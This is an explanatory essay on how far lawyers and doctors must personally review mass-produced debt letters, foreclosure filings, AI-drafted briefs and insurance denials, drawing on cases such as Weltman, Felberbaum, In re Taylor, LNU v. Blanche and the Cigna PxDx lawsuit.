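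This is hard to reconcile with the earlier letter cases, including *Nielsen*, in which the lawyer had glanced at a line of data for every debtor and still lost. Philip Jackson, the lawyer in *Clomon*, had also approved the wording of his letters and the procedure for sending them. Weltman's lawyers did much more than Jackson to investigate clients and supervise staff, and their letters carried no individual lawyer's signature. But the biggest difference is that earlier courts had asked whether a lawyer took part in the decision to write to a particular debtor, while Nugent asked whether lawyers took part in the collection process as a whole. A firm that lawyers own and manage could hardly fail his test. The earlier appeals court decisions did not bind him, because Ohio is outside those courts' territory.

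### The jury's two answers

Nugent had an advisory jury, whose findings a judge may accept or reject. The jurors found that the CFPB had proved that the letters contained something false, deceptive or misleading, but had not proved that Weltman's lawyers "were not meaningfully involved in the debt collection process".

Both answers could be right. A juror might have thought that the letter implied a lawyer had looked at the reader's own account, and also that lawyers played a large part in running the business. The jurors gave no reasons, so this is only a guess. Nugent accepted the second answer and rejected the first. The CFPB's only theory was that the letters misled people because lawyers were not meaningfully involved, so the second answer was enough to decide the case.

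### A survey of 634 people

Unlike the plaintiffs in the earlier letter cases, the CFPB had tried to measure what readers believed. Ronald Goodstein, a marketing professor at Georgetown University, surveyed 634 people who had used a credit card or borrowed money in the past five years. He split them into three groups and showed each group a different version of the letter.

| Version of the letter | Share who thought a lawyer had reviewed the account |
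|---|---:|
| Weltman's actual letter, with "Attorneys at Law" | 40% |
| The firm's full name, with "collection services" instead | 20% |
| The initials "WW&R" instead of the full name | 13% |

Nugent did not find this evidence credible. Goodstein had not told people what "reviewed" meant, so some might have been thinking of the kind of work Weltman's lawyers did. Goodstein also had not asked whether they would feel misled if they knew about that work, or whether a lawyer's review would affect their decision to pay. Nugent also noted that 20% believed a lawyer's review had taken place even when the letter did not mention lawyers.

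That last objection is the weakest. Researchers include altered versions because some people will give the same answer whatever they read, so the useful figure is the difference between the groups. That difference was 20 points for the second version and 27 for the third. If the groups were about equal in size, chance alone is very unlikely to explain either gap. The lawyer wording probably made more people believe that a lawyer had reviewed the account. But the survey could not establish what kind of review they imagined or whether they cared, and Goodstein did not limit it to people who were behind on their debts.

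Weltman's lawyers also got Goodstein to describe how he ran the survey. He had designed it, but other people recruited the participants, conducted the initial interviews and programmed it. He testified that he was still "meaningfully involved" because they worked under his supervision. The comparison was clever but limited, because Goodstein was vouching for the survey as a whole, and participants had no reason to think he had personally considered their answers.

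### Whether the false impression mattered

Nugent's second reason for his decision was materiality. In his court, a misleading statement violates the FDCPA only if it is likely to influence the least sophisticated consumer's decision about whether or when to pay. He found no evidence that the references to lawyers had influenced anyone. Weltman had handed over more than a million recorded phone calls, and the CFPB cited none of them as evidence of confusion or harm.

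The fact that consumers didn't mention a lawyer's review on the calls is weaker evidence than it seems, since a person who wrongly believed that a lawyer had checked the debt would have no reason to bring it up. The firm's own training manuals are better evidence. According to them, consumers might wrongly assume that a law firm would automatically sue, and some might prioritize debts it was collecting because it was in a better position to sue than a collection agency. Nugent described these passages but did not return to them in his findings.

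He may have thought they supported a different point. Earlier in the opinion he wrote that creating a legitimate fear of the real consequences of owing a valid debt is not deceptive. Weltman did sue people in the seven states where its lawyers had licenses, so readers who paid because a law firm can sue were not misled, unlike those who paid because a lawyer seemed to have checked the balance. The manuals are evidence of the first reaction, and the survey did not cover the second.

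In *Avila*, Judge Evans assumed that a lawyer's letter puts more pressure on a debtor, and he did not require a survey. Under Nugent's approach, the plaintiff has to prove both what readers believe and how that belief affects their payments. That is reasonable to ask of a federal agency, but few individual debtors could afford the research.

### The Ohio letterhead case

Nugent also relied on *Sheriff v. Gillie*, which the Supreme Court had decided unanimously in 2016. Ohio's attorney general hired private lawyers as "special counsel" to collect debts owed to public institutions, such as state universities and hospitals. The attorney general's office required these lawyers to write on its letterhead. Two debtors argued that this was misleading because the lawyers did not work for the office.

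Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg rejected the argument because the letterhead correctly showed whose authority the lawyers were writing under, and the signature block explained their role. Mann's *Justices reject claim that "special" outside counsel mislead borrowers* recounts that some debtors had phoned the attorney general's office to ask whether the letters were genuine, and the office always told them yes. Mann expected the ruling to make appeals courts more hesitant to find deception in ordinary business letters.

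Nugent took from *Gillie* the principle that a letter is not misleading if the letterhead and signature are accurate and the sender clearly identifies itself as a debt collector. But *Gillie* was about who had sent the letters and for whom, not what the lawyers had done before sending them, so it cannot settle whether Weltman's letters implied a review. The Supreme Court also warned that its reasoning "may not carry over to other debt-collector relationships", as the National Consumer Law Center explains in *Special Counsel's Authorized Use of Attorney General Letterhead Not FDCPA Violation*. The Center also points out that the Court left open whether a misleading statement has to be material.

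Weltman had a closer link to Ohio's program. It had been special counsel, and Richard Cordray, then the state's attorney general, had approved its letters and required it to use the words "Attorney at Law". Later, as director of the CFPB, Cordray authorized the lawsuit against Weltman. Nugent mentioned this twice in his findings. The history embarrassed the CFPB and supported the firm's claim of good faith, but it is not evidence of how debtors understood the letters.

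### What a minute per letter would have cost

If a lawyer had spent one minute on each of the 4.2 million letters, the reviews would have taken 70,000 hours, which is full-time work for five or six lawyers over that period of a little more than six years. Weltman had about 60 lawyers at the time of the trial and at times had employed more than 120, so it probably had enough lawyers to look briefly at every account. Ten minutes per letter would have required about 56 lawyers, nearly as many as the firm had at the time of the trial.

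Whether the brief look would have been better than what Weltman did depends on the kind of mistake. If a client has miscalculated the interest on 5% of its accounts, a lawyer who checks 60 accounts at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one, and can then make the client correct them all. That is a much better use of an hour than glancing at 60 lines of data. But if the mistake affects only one account in a thousand, a sample of 60 has about a 6% chance of including one. Across 4.2 million letters, a mistake that rare would produce 4,200 wrong demands.

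Process-level review is therefore good at finding repeated faults but poor at protecting a person with an unusual problem, such as a payment that the bank credited to someone else. Nugent's opinion does not give the number of accounts that the lawyers sampled or the share of errors they found, so it is impossible to judge how well the process worked. His finding that the lawyers were involved does not establish that the letters were accurate.

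Weltman could also easily have added a sentence like the one in *Greco*, telling readers that no lawyer had yet reviewed their account.

### Whether the ruling would cover a lawsuit

Soon after the decision, the Ohio malpractice insurer OBLIC told lawyers that the factors in Nugent's opinion might serve as "a good template". OBLIC's *"Meaningful Involvement" for Collection Attorneys* (2018) also cautioned that the decision came from only a district court. A firm that used the template for lawsuits would take a large risk.

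Nugent's reasoning depended heavily on how the letters differed from a complaint. The letters did not mention legal action and had no lawyer's signature, and he found that Weltman was not practicing law when it sent them. A complaint is legal action, and under Rule 11 the lawyer who signs it certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry into that case. Weltman also treated the two differently. Non-lawyers used criteria from the firm's lawyers to decide which accounts were eligible for a suit, but a lawyer had to review each account before the firm sued.

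A defendant could still use Nugent's broad phrase about involvement in "the debt collection process". Pressler & Pressler made much the same argument about its suit against Daniel Bock, saying that lawyers had designed the firm's system. The argument failed because the signature implied something about Bock's own case.

In *Rossi v. Kohn Law Firm, S.C.* (2020), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin observed that claims about complaints had become more frequent. Natalie Rossi challenged only the implication that the lawyer who signed the complaint had assessed the claim, not the judgment of several thousand dollars against her. In a Wisconsin case that insideARM described, a firm logged one time stamp at 4:04, after a lawyer reviewed a complaint, and another at 4:05, when the complaint went to staff for filing. The judge refused to decide without a trial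 whether the review was meaningful. The one-minute gap between the stamps could not be used to decide this, because the review was already over at 4:04.

### A minute or less in Felberbaum

In *Felberbaum*, a lawyer did open the debtor's file. Raizy Felberbaum had stopped paying her Citibank card, and the debt buyer Cavalry bought the account and hired the law firm Mandarich. In March 2019 the firm sent her a letter on its letterhead demanding $7,329.85. Matsumoto (2022) recorded in *Felberbaum v. Mandarich Law Group, LLP* that Cavalry had given the firm the bill of sale for the debt, the bank's affidavit of the sale, an extract of the account data, and statements from 2014 to 2018. This was far more than the seven items Mitchell Slamowitz had received in *Miller*.

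Matthew Salyer, a Mandarich lawyer, swore that he had read these documents before the letter went out and had concluded that Cavalry owned the account, that Felberbaum had incurred the debt and still owed it, and that no bankruptcy or fraud prevented collection. He said he had followed the firm's "Attorney Meaningful Involvement Procedure", which requires a lawyer to review the file before each stage of collection.

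Felberbaum pointed to the firm's activity log, which listed 39 tasks on her account. Salyer had performed only two of them, both within the same minute. He had not recorded how long he spent and had no independent memory of the file. The log also did not show which documents he had opened. Judge Matsumoto decided that none of this contradicted Salyer's sworn account and ruled for the firm without a trial.

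In *Felberbaum v. Mandarich Law Group, LLP* (2023), three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed that Salyer's review was meaningful, so the firm did not need a disclaimer. They accepted that software and non-lawyers might have done several of the steps and that Salyer might have spent less than a minute. But the court had "never established a specific minimum period of review time". It looks at what information the lawyer reviewed, how long the review took, and whether the lawyer exercised legal judgment. Felberbaum could name only one thing Salyer had left out, a specific plan to sue if she did not pay, and the judges did not think a letter required one. The ruling is a summary order, which has no precedential effect.

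### When the reviewer is the main witness

A plaintiff in Felberbaum's position has to disprove a claim about another person's thinking. A judge can decide a case without a trial if the parties have no genuine dispute about the important facts. Liman (2024), in *Rosa v. Mandarich Law Group*, restated the rule that a party cannot create such a dispute just by saying that the other side's sworn statements are not credible. Felberbaum therefore needed evidence of her own, but the firm held most of the evidence that existed.

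The same appeals court had been more cautious in 2003, when it refused to let the firms in *Miller* win on their lawyers' written statements. But Miller had not yet had a chance to question the lawyers or see their records, whereas Felberbaum's case was past that stage. After the *Miller* trial, Judge Mauskopf disbelieved Slamowitz partly because of gaps in his firm's log. Salyer never testified at a trial, so no judge or jury assessed his credibility in that way.

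The log in *Felberbaum* was ambiguous. Salyer could have read the documents for ten minutes and then completed both tasks in quick succession. But if he did everything in a minute, he would have had less than five seconds for each document, since there were ten statements in the file.

The file also contained an unusual gap between two dates. The letter gave the date of Felberbaum's last payment as November 2014, but the bank did not charge off the account until 2018, far later than the usual six months. There may be a simple explanation, but the date of the last payment often determines the deadline for suing, so an attentive lawyer might have stopped to check it. A note written in March 2019 about the gap would have been much stronger evidence that he had used his judgment than an affidavit written after the lawsuit began. The appeals court did not mention the dates.

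Matsumoto was less willing to rule for a firm that offered no lawyer's affidavit. In *Solovyova*, a case against the law firm Grossman & Karaszewski, she refused judgment to both sides. The consumer had raised doubts about the lawyers' involvement but had not proved that it was missing, and the firm had offered no lawyer's declaration or documents to show that it took place. The firm had written that it was "relying entirely on information provided by our client". Smith Debnam's *Ambiguous Language in Validation Notice Creates Disputed Issue of Material Fact* explains that this wording fell somewhere between the clear disclaimer in *Greco* and no disclaimer at all.

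A firm that reads these cases might conclude that it should prepare a good affidavit but keep poor records of its lawyers' reviews. Pressler & Pressler lost partly because its computers had timed the review to the second, whereas Mandarich's lawyer had no time record that anyone could use against him. The CFPB's orders against Hanna and Forster & Garbus reduce the incentive to keep poor records by requiring each firm to prove from its own software that the lawyer accessed the account.

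Mandarich had already defeated the same kind of claim in *Parker v. Mandarich Law Group, LLP*, where Matsumoto (2021) granted the firm judgment without a trial. These consistent wins may mean that Mandarich's procedure is sound, or that its affidavits are hard to challenge.

### The industry's case against the doctrine

Many collection lawyers think that courts should not examine their reviews at all. Tomio Narita, who defends collectors, gives the fullest version of this argument in *Why the Meaningful Involvement Doctrine Should Not Exist Under the FDCPA*. He starts from the text of the statute. Subsection (3) forbids falsely implying that a communication is from an attorney, and a letter from a law firm really is from attorneys. Like the NCBA, he notes that the Act never mentions "meaningful involvement". In his view, Congress banned lies but did not set a standard of care for lawyers,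 whom the courts traditionally regulate. He thinks the client and the lawyer should decide how much to review a debt, if at all.

Narita reads *Clomon* and *Avila* as cases about particular false statements. The letters carried facsimile signatures and threatened or suggested lawsuits, and the *Avila* court doubted that Rubin's office sued anyone. That reading fits *Weltman* quite well, since Weltman's letters had neither a lawyer's signature nor a threat. But it does not account for the *Avila* court's holding that a lawyer's letter implies a considered judgment about the debt.

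The CFPB answered the textual argument in 2020, when it dropped its proposed safe harbor. The Act bans "any" misleading representation, not just those in subsection (3), and a lawyer who submits court papers without meaningful involvement makes a false representation by implication. The CFPB's reading seems better. If the doctrine depended only on whether the sender had a law license, the word "implication" in subsection (3) would have little effect in these cases, and the general ban would have none.

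Narita is right that the Act does not require any particular quality of legal work. But the doctrine does not require it for letters either, because a firm can do no review and admit it, as the firm in *Greco* did. Some collection lawyers reply that they lose either way. In a post, insideARM (2019) complained that consumers sue firms both for implying that a lawyer was involved and for denying it. Its example was a suit against Forster & Garbus that a federal court in Wisconsin had just dismissed.

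A firm cannot disclaim its duty to review a complaint, so here the doctrine does come closer to regulating legal practice. But Rule 11 already imposes that duty on the lawyer. Collection lawyers say that courts and state bars should enforce it, and courts sometimes do. In *Sofaly v. Portfolio Recovery Associates* (2025), an appeals court upheld Rule 11 sanctions against consumer lawyers who had written confusing dispute letters by hand, hoping that a debt collector would overlook them and give the lawyers a reason to sue. Unlike most people facing a debt suit, the debt collector could pay lawyers to investigate and ask for sanctions.

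The objection about privilege is more serious. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients about legal advice, and the work-product doctrine protects material that lawyers prepare for litigation. Commenters told the CFPB that lawsuits over attorney involvement would force firms to reveal both. The objection is strongest when a case depends on the lawyer's reasoning, as *Felberbaum* did. Mandarich won by telling the court what its lawyer had concluded about its client's claim, and another client might not want its lawyer to disclose such conclusions. A log of the records a lawyer opened would reveal less, but it cannot fully show that the lawyer used judgment, so some conflict with privilege will remain.

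### Decisions since 2024

No appeals court appears to have ruled directly on the doctrine from 2024 through 2026. NCLC (2026) summarized every published appeals decision on the FDCPA from 2025, and none concerned attorney involvement. Several were decided on standing. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but NCLC notes that this changed neither the FDCPA nor the agency's debt collection regulation.

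Mandarich won again in *Rosa*, the 2024 case in which Liman restated the rule about sworn statements. This claim was about a different kind of letter, which asked William Rosa for an affidavit, identification and any police report after he told the firm that a $9,427.70 Citibank debt resulted from identity theft. Liman held that the letter was not misleading. Rosa had urged him to disregard the firm's witness, a Mandarich lawyer who could not identify some documents when questioned under oath. Liman replied that the firm relied less on her statements than on business records whose authenticity Rosa did not dispute.

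But Mandarich already had the card application, the statements, the card agreement and the sale documents for Rosa's account. If a thief had opened the account in Rosa's name, those papers could have looked the same. Even a lawyer who read every page might have had no reason to doubt the debt until Rosa disputed it.

A person who waits too long to dispute a debt may lose the chance. In *Delgado v. Midland Credit Management* (2025), which NCLC also summarized, a consumer alleged that a debt buyer had tried to collect a debt it did not own. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest, held that an earlier default judgment in Minnesota had settled who owned the debt, because state law required the buyer to prove its chain of ownership before winning by default.

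## In re Taylor and AI-drafted filings, where lawyers signed what a computer supplied

Lawyers also owe the court a duty of inquiry under Rule 11 and its equivalents, whether or not a document misleads a consumer. Judges have enforced this duty against lawyers who trusted a bank's automated data and, more recently, against lawyers who filed briefs citing cases that AI had invented. These rulings show when a lawyer may rely on information from a computer better than the FDCPA cases do.

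### Thousands of foreclosure affidavits a month

In the summer of 2010, lawyers contesting foreclosures questioned employees of GMAC, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo under oath. The employees had signed affidavits swearing that they personally knew the facts of each loan. Their testimony exposed what became known as robo-signing, which the Congressional Research Service describes in *“Robo-Signing” and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* as having a small number of people sign large numbers of affidavits and other legal documents.

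Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC testified that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 foreclosure documents a month, and possibly 10,000. According to ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal*, neither he nor his team checked that the information was accurate. At 10,000 documents a month and 40 hours a week, he would have had about a minute for each. The ABA Journal reported that GMAC halted evictions in 23 states. Beth Ann Cottrell, a Chase employee, said she had no personal knowledge of what she signed but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge." In 2007, before the *Miller* case went to trial, Judge Dearie had criticized much the same practice, calling it "double reliance".

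GMAC and other mortgage companies agreed to the National Mortgage Settlement in 2012. The settlement's rules for affiants, the people who sign affidavits, also appear in the *Settlement Term Sheet* (2014) from a later case against another company, Ocwen. Affiants had to review reliable evidence of the borrower's default and of the right to foreclose, including who owned the loan. The companies had to give their staff "reasonable time" for this and could not use volume-based pay that encouraged haste.

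The settlement let affiants gain personal knowledge by reading a company's own records. That made honest affidavits possible on a large scale, but an honest affiant could still swear to a wrong figure if the records were wrong. The settlement partly dealt with this by requiring an independent reviewer to check the companies' account systems periodically.

### A $540 dispute over flood insurance

Niles and Angela Taylor filed for bankruptcy in September 2007. HSBC, which held their mortgage, believed their house was in a flood zone, so it bought flood insurance and billed them about $180 a month for it. The Taylors disputed the charge and kept making their regular mortgage payments. Judge Fuentes explained in *In re Taylor* (2011) that HSBC recorded each one as partial, so the couple appeared to fall further behind every month. The insurance dispute eventually ended in their favor.

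A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses foreclosure, and a lender that wants to go ahead has to ask the court for permission. In January 2008 HSBC gave that job to the Udren law firm through NewTrak, a platform run by an outside vendor called LPS. NewTrak selected law firms and generated their instructions without direct human involvement. It gave the Udren firm the Taylors' name and address, the loan number, payment amounts, late fees and amounts past due, but none of the letters about flood insurance. The firm could have contacted HSBC, but the bank's arrangements discouraged this, and at least one of the firm's lawyers thought it was forbidden.

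Staff who were not lawyers drafted a motion from the NewTrak data. According to the motion, the Taylors had not made their payments since November, owed $4,367, and had little or no equity in their home. Lorraine Doyle, a managing attorney with 27 years of experience, compared the draft with printouts of the NewTrak screens but did not log in to the system herself.

Even this comparison should have raised a question, because NewTrak had apparently supplied no information about the Taylors' equity. Doyle later admitted that the statement was just part of the form. The motion also subtracted an unexplained "suspense balance" of $1,040. Mortgage companies often hold partial payments in suspense accounts, so an attentive reader might have asked where that money came from if the Taylors had stopped paying.

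The Taylors responded in February with copies of six checks, four of which HSBC had already cashed. In March they objected to HSBC's proof of claim, a separate filing that stated what they owed. Another law firm had prepared it from HSBC's database, and nobody at HSBC had reviewed it. The Taylors pointed out that the monthly payment was wrong and explained the insurance dispute. Doyle replied that all the figures were accurate, although her own motion had given a different monthly payment.

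The Udren firm had also sent the Taylors formal requests to admit that they had paid nothing. The Taylors' lawyer did not answer, and under the court's rules a party who doesn't answer within 30 days has admitted the point. At a hearing in May, a junior associate from the Udren firm acknowledged that HSBC had received the November payment but still asked the judge to rule for the bank because of the unanswered requests.

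The judge refused and told him to get a payment record from HSBC. In June the lawyer reported that he had asked for one repeatedly through NewTrak and could not reach his client directly. The judge calculated that the firm had turned a dispute over at most $540 into a claim for $4,367 and an attempt to clear the way for foreclosure.

### When a lawyer may trust supplied information

After four hearings, the judge imposed sanctions under Rule 9011, the bankruptcy version of Rule 11. A district judge reversed them, but in 2011 the Third Circuit restored most of them. Fuentes accepted that lawyers could hardly work if they had to investigate every fact a client gave them. He listed five factors that courts sometimes use to decide whether an inquiry was reasonable:

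- how much time the lawyer had to investigate
- whether the lawyer had to depend on the client for the facts
- how plausible the legal position was
- whether another lawyer had referred the case
- how complex the facts and the law were

Judges do not have to apply these mechanically. Fuentes thought a lawyer can generally rely on a client's information if it is plausible on its face and the client's own records appear to confirm it. This is more lenient than Judge Mauskopf's ruling after the *Miller* trial, which required the lawyer to read the card agreement and the store's file. If Doyle had asked HSBC what it knew about the missed payments and received a plausible but false answer, she might have avoided sanctions.

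But Doyle never asked, and accepted whatever HSBC chose in advance to send her. Fuentes wrote that a lawyer must decide which facts are likely to matter and try to get them from the client. Doyle also ignored the canceled checks, the Taylors' objection and the conflict between the two monthly payments. She was really relying on a vendor's system rather than on HSBC. She did not know where the system's data came from, could not compare it with original documents, and effectively could not question HSBC about it. Fuentes concluded that she had "essentially abdicated her professional judgment to a black box."

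He stressed that lawyers may use databases and even some automated communication with clients, but may not engage in "rubber-stamping of the results of an automated process". He also rejected the argument that the firm's statements were literally true. Some were false, and others were misleading because they left out the partial payments and the reason for the dispute.

The clearest warnings came from the Taylors themselves, but many people in financial trouble never respond. If the Taylors had stayed silent, only the missing equity data and the unusual suspense balance could have alerted Doyle. A rule that lawyers must react to warning signs therefore does little to protect people who stay silent. The duty to ask the client for relevant facts protects them better because it applies before anyone objects.

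The penalties were light. Fuentes recorded that Doyle had to take three credits of training in professional responsibility and help teach the firm's lawyers about Rule 9011 and NewTrak. HSBC had to write to all the law firms it used in bankruptcies to say they could contact it directly. The letter may have been the more useful remedy, because it removed a reason for lawyers not to ask HSBC questions. The decision binds the federal trial courts in the Third Circuit, but it does not settle how long a review must take.

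### Counting the invented cases

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge fined two lawyers $5,000 in 2023 over a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of similar decisions worldwide. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, put the total at more than 2,000 in November. The legal data company Vaquill AI (2026) found 2,184 entries in October, including 1,492 from the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American entries and lawyers for 587. Entries involving American lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by early October.

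Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It is therefore not a count of sanctions, and it leaves out mistakes that no court discussed. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, so the totals cannot give an error rate. Some of the growth in the totals must come from wider use. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

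Invented cases are also unusually easy to prove, because court decisions are public and a judge can look up a citation in seconds. The Taylors' payments were in private records, which the court saw only because the couple produced their checks. The database may therefore reflect which mistakes courts can detect more than which are most common.

### Sethi's signature on another person's brief

The Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) arose from an asylum case. Mike Sethi, who managed a California immigration firm, signed briefs that an unlicensed law graduate had written. The opening brief cited two cases that do not exist, and the reply brief cited a real decision about a late filing as though it concerned translation errors. Sethi and his colleague William Rounds admitted that they "do not normally vet citations" when reviewing such drafts, which the judges called "an extraordinary confession."

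Sethi and Rounds said they had not suspected AI because the firm prohibited it and required its writers to check their own citations. The judges did not accept this excuse. In their view, Sethi's signature attested that he had personally reviewed the brief and the authorities it cited, no matter how someone else had produced the draft. A lawyer breaks the rules "at the point of signing and filing", so it generally makes no difference whether a person or a machine invented the case. The ban may have made things worse by giving both lawyers a reason not to check the draft.

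The judges distinguished fabrications, such as a case that does not exist, from inaccuracies, such as a real case that does not support the argument. Software can find most fabrications by looking up each citation, much as a scrub finds bankruptcies. But that check would miss a false description of a real case, just as a scrub misses a wrong balance, so someone has to read the case. The judges thought inaccuracies might prove more dangerous in the long run because they are harder to notice. In 2024 tests, two commercial legal research tools gave fabricated or inaccurate answers to 17% and 33% of questions. Newer tools probably do better, but the judges still expected a lawyer to do more than confirm that a citation is real and roughly on topic.

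Some court rules now cover both kinds of mistake. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes one that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

Each lawyer had to pay $2,500, lost the right to practice before the court for six months, and must disclose any AI use in filings for two years, according to the ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*. Much of the punishment was for their conduct afterward. Sethi described the invented cases as typographical errors and offered replacements that did not support his arguments. Rounds repeatedly denied to the judges that anyone had used AI, then admitted that someone might have. The Ninth Circuit wrote that an early, honest explanation might have led to lighter sanctions, so the penalties are a poor measure of how seriously the court took the lack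 of review alone.

The asylum seekers won their appeal anyway. The government's lawyers did not mention the invented cases when they replied, and Rounds found them himself while preparing for the hearing. Even an opponent with lawyers is not always a dependable check. Five days after the ruling, a Mississippi judge removed all four lawyers from a fee dispute in which both sides had cited invented cases, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

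### Why AI research needs more checking than a client's records

The factors in *Taylor* help explain why judges are stricter about AI-generated citations than about facts from a client. Often only the client knows when a borrower paid or what a store's staff wrote in their notes, so the lawyer has to rely on the client, but a lawyer can check what a chatbot says about a published decision by reading it.

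The warning signs also differ. Doyle might have had little reason to doubt a plausible payment record until something contradicted it. A lawyer who uses AI for legal research knows, or should know, that such tools invent cases and misstate real ones. That risk is present in every draft, so the lawyer can't wait for a citation to look suspicious before checking it.

This leaves open how much checking lawyers should do as the tools improve. The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that the amount of verification depends on the tool and the task, as Vaquill AI notes. On that approach, a more reliable tool would need less checking. The Ninth Circuit's rule is less flexible, because it requires the signer to read every cited authority, including those that a human assistant found. Reading twenty cases for a brief is manageable, and a lawyer can always cite fewer. Applying the same rule to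 every document behind 600 debt complaints a day would require much more work.

### A good policy that three lawyers did not follow

Butler Snow, a large law firm, was defending a former head of Alabama's prison system and had earned more than $40 million from the state since 2020. It had been more careful than Sethi's firm. *When AI Policies Fail* (Artigliere, 2025) notes that Butler Snow had a committee to oversee its written AI policies. According to the case tracker Legal AI Governance, its lawyers needed written approval to use AI and had to verify the results independently.

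In *Johnson v. Dunn*, the firm filed two motions with five citations that were either invented or did not support the argument. Matthew Reeves, a partner, got the citations from ChatGPT and did not check them. William Cranford, who worked on the drafts, filed at least one of the motions under his login. William Lunsford, who led the practice group and whose name was on the motions, did not check the citations either.

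Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded all three lawyers and disqualified them from the case in July 2025. She also required them to give her order to their clients and to the opposing lawyers and judges in their other cases. Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025) reported that she considered the firm's repeated warnings a reason for harsher punishment and wrote that the lapse required "more than a fine and reprimand". The firm avoided sanctions because it had "acted reasonably" to prevent the problem, according to the ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*.

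That seems fair to the firm, but a policy is weak evidence that anyone checked a particular brief. In *Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security*, the owner of another firm explained that a supervising attorney reviewed the citations in every brief before filing. Several citations in one brief were still inaccurate or did not support the argument. A written rule and a named reviewer are not enough if the firm doesn't test whether the reviewer catches mistakes.

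### Who answers for the result

In *Taylor*, every organization in the chain could blame another. HSBC had handed its records to LPS, LPS seemed to see itself as only a conduit, and the lawyers relied on what NewTrak showed them. Fuentes held that they could not all escape responsibility this way and that the lawyers who certified the facts to the court must answer for them. He also upheld the sanctions against the Udren firm because its emphasis on volume and speed had led to the violations. Butler Snow avoided sanctions because its lawyers had acted against its system, whereas Doyle's failures came from following the Udren firm's system.

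Fuentes spared Mark Udren, the firm's sole partner, because owning the firm was his only connection to the case. A supervisor whose name is on the document is in a weaker position. In the Northern District of California's *Hill v. Workday, Inc* (2026), an associate, Katherine Cervantes, signed a brief that cited an invented case and misdescribed a real one. Her boss, Lenden Webb, had not drafted, signed or read it, but the signature block listed him as one of the plaintiff's lawyers. The judge ordered him to pay $1,001 personally and take four hours of training, half of it on supervising junior lawyers and staff. The judge relied on local rules and the court's own power to discipline lawyers, because Rule 11 did not apply to a brief about discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial.

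Cervantes had used CoCounsel, an AI tool sold to lawyers. Webb said a sales representative had told him there was "no way" it could invent cases, but he had also read the company's disclaimer about accuracy. After the mistake, his firm bought citation-checking software, held training sessions and told staff to read every cited case. The judge approved of these steps but was still concerned that Webb had not described any procedure for checking the citations himself.

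The judge's standing order also requires lawyers who use AI to keep records of their compliance, such as their prompts. The prompts would show what a lawyer asked the tool, but not whether the lawyer read the cases it suggested.

Courts have not agreed on how much responsibility a lawyer bears when they join late or play a small part. In an Oklahoma case that the Northern District of California discussed, the judge admonished a local lawyer because his name had given defective filings undeserved legitimacy. In November 2026, a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over an AI-generated mistake, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third, the local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility. The short notice may have reduced his penalty,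 but it did not excuse him for signing.

The organization that controls the information can share the blame. HSBC limited what its lawyers could see, and the bankruptcy judge sanctioned it for practices that contributed to the violations. HSBC did not appeal, so the sanction stood, and the Third Circuit did not decide how far a company is responsible for a system that keeps the human reviewer from finding the facts.

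## Cigna and UnitedHealth, where doctors' review of insurance denials is disputed

In two lawsuits, patients accuse Cigna and UnitedHealth, two of the largest American health insurers, of letting software make decisions that the companies had promised a doctor or other clinician would make. Insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary, but many states require a doctor working for the insurer to review the claim first. Neither lawsuit has reached trial, and both companies deny the main accusations.

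### Denials signed in batches

In the fall of 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a blood test because of persistent bone pain. The test confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, but Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill. The denial letter carried the signature of Cheryl Dopke, one of the doctors Cigna employs as medical directors to review claims. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Dopke had denied about 60,000 claims in a single month.

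The denials came from a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Alan Muney, a former pediatrician whom Cigna recruited in 2010, built it with his team. They listed the tests and procedures that Cigna would accept for particular illnesses. Software compared each claim with the list and, if the procedure did not match the diagnosis, marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director. Former employees said the directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters.

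In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". The software does seem to have been a lookup far simpler than a modern AI model. But the label matters little, because the dispute is about what the doctors did after the software sorted the claims.

Muney argued that the list let Cigna cheaply identify claims it already had a right to deny. As in *Weltman*, professionals had used their judgment to set the criteria instead of to review each case. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims sent for denial lacked even basic information such as the patient's gender.

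Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because Van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. He could hardly have documented one without a test, so the second denial shows that a doctor can consult a patient's records and still reason badly. An outside doctor then read the records and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

### Where the 1.2 seconds came from

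The best-known finding in ProPublica's report is that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica took these figures from internal Cigna spreadsheets. Medical directors received monthly scorecards showing how quickly they had cleared their PxDx cases, but the report does not explain how the average was calculated.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials would take 100 hours. Dopke denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which would have taken her about 40 hours at that rate. Two colleagues denied more than 80,000 and 63,000 claims over two months.

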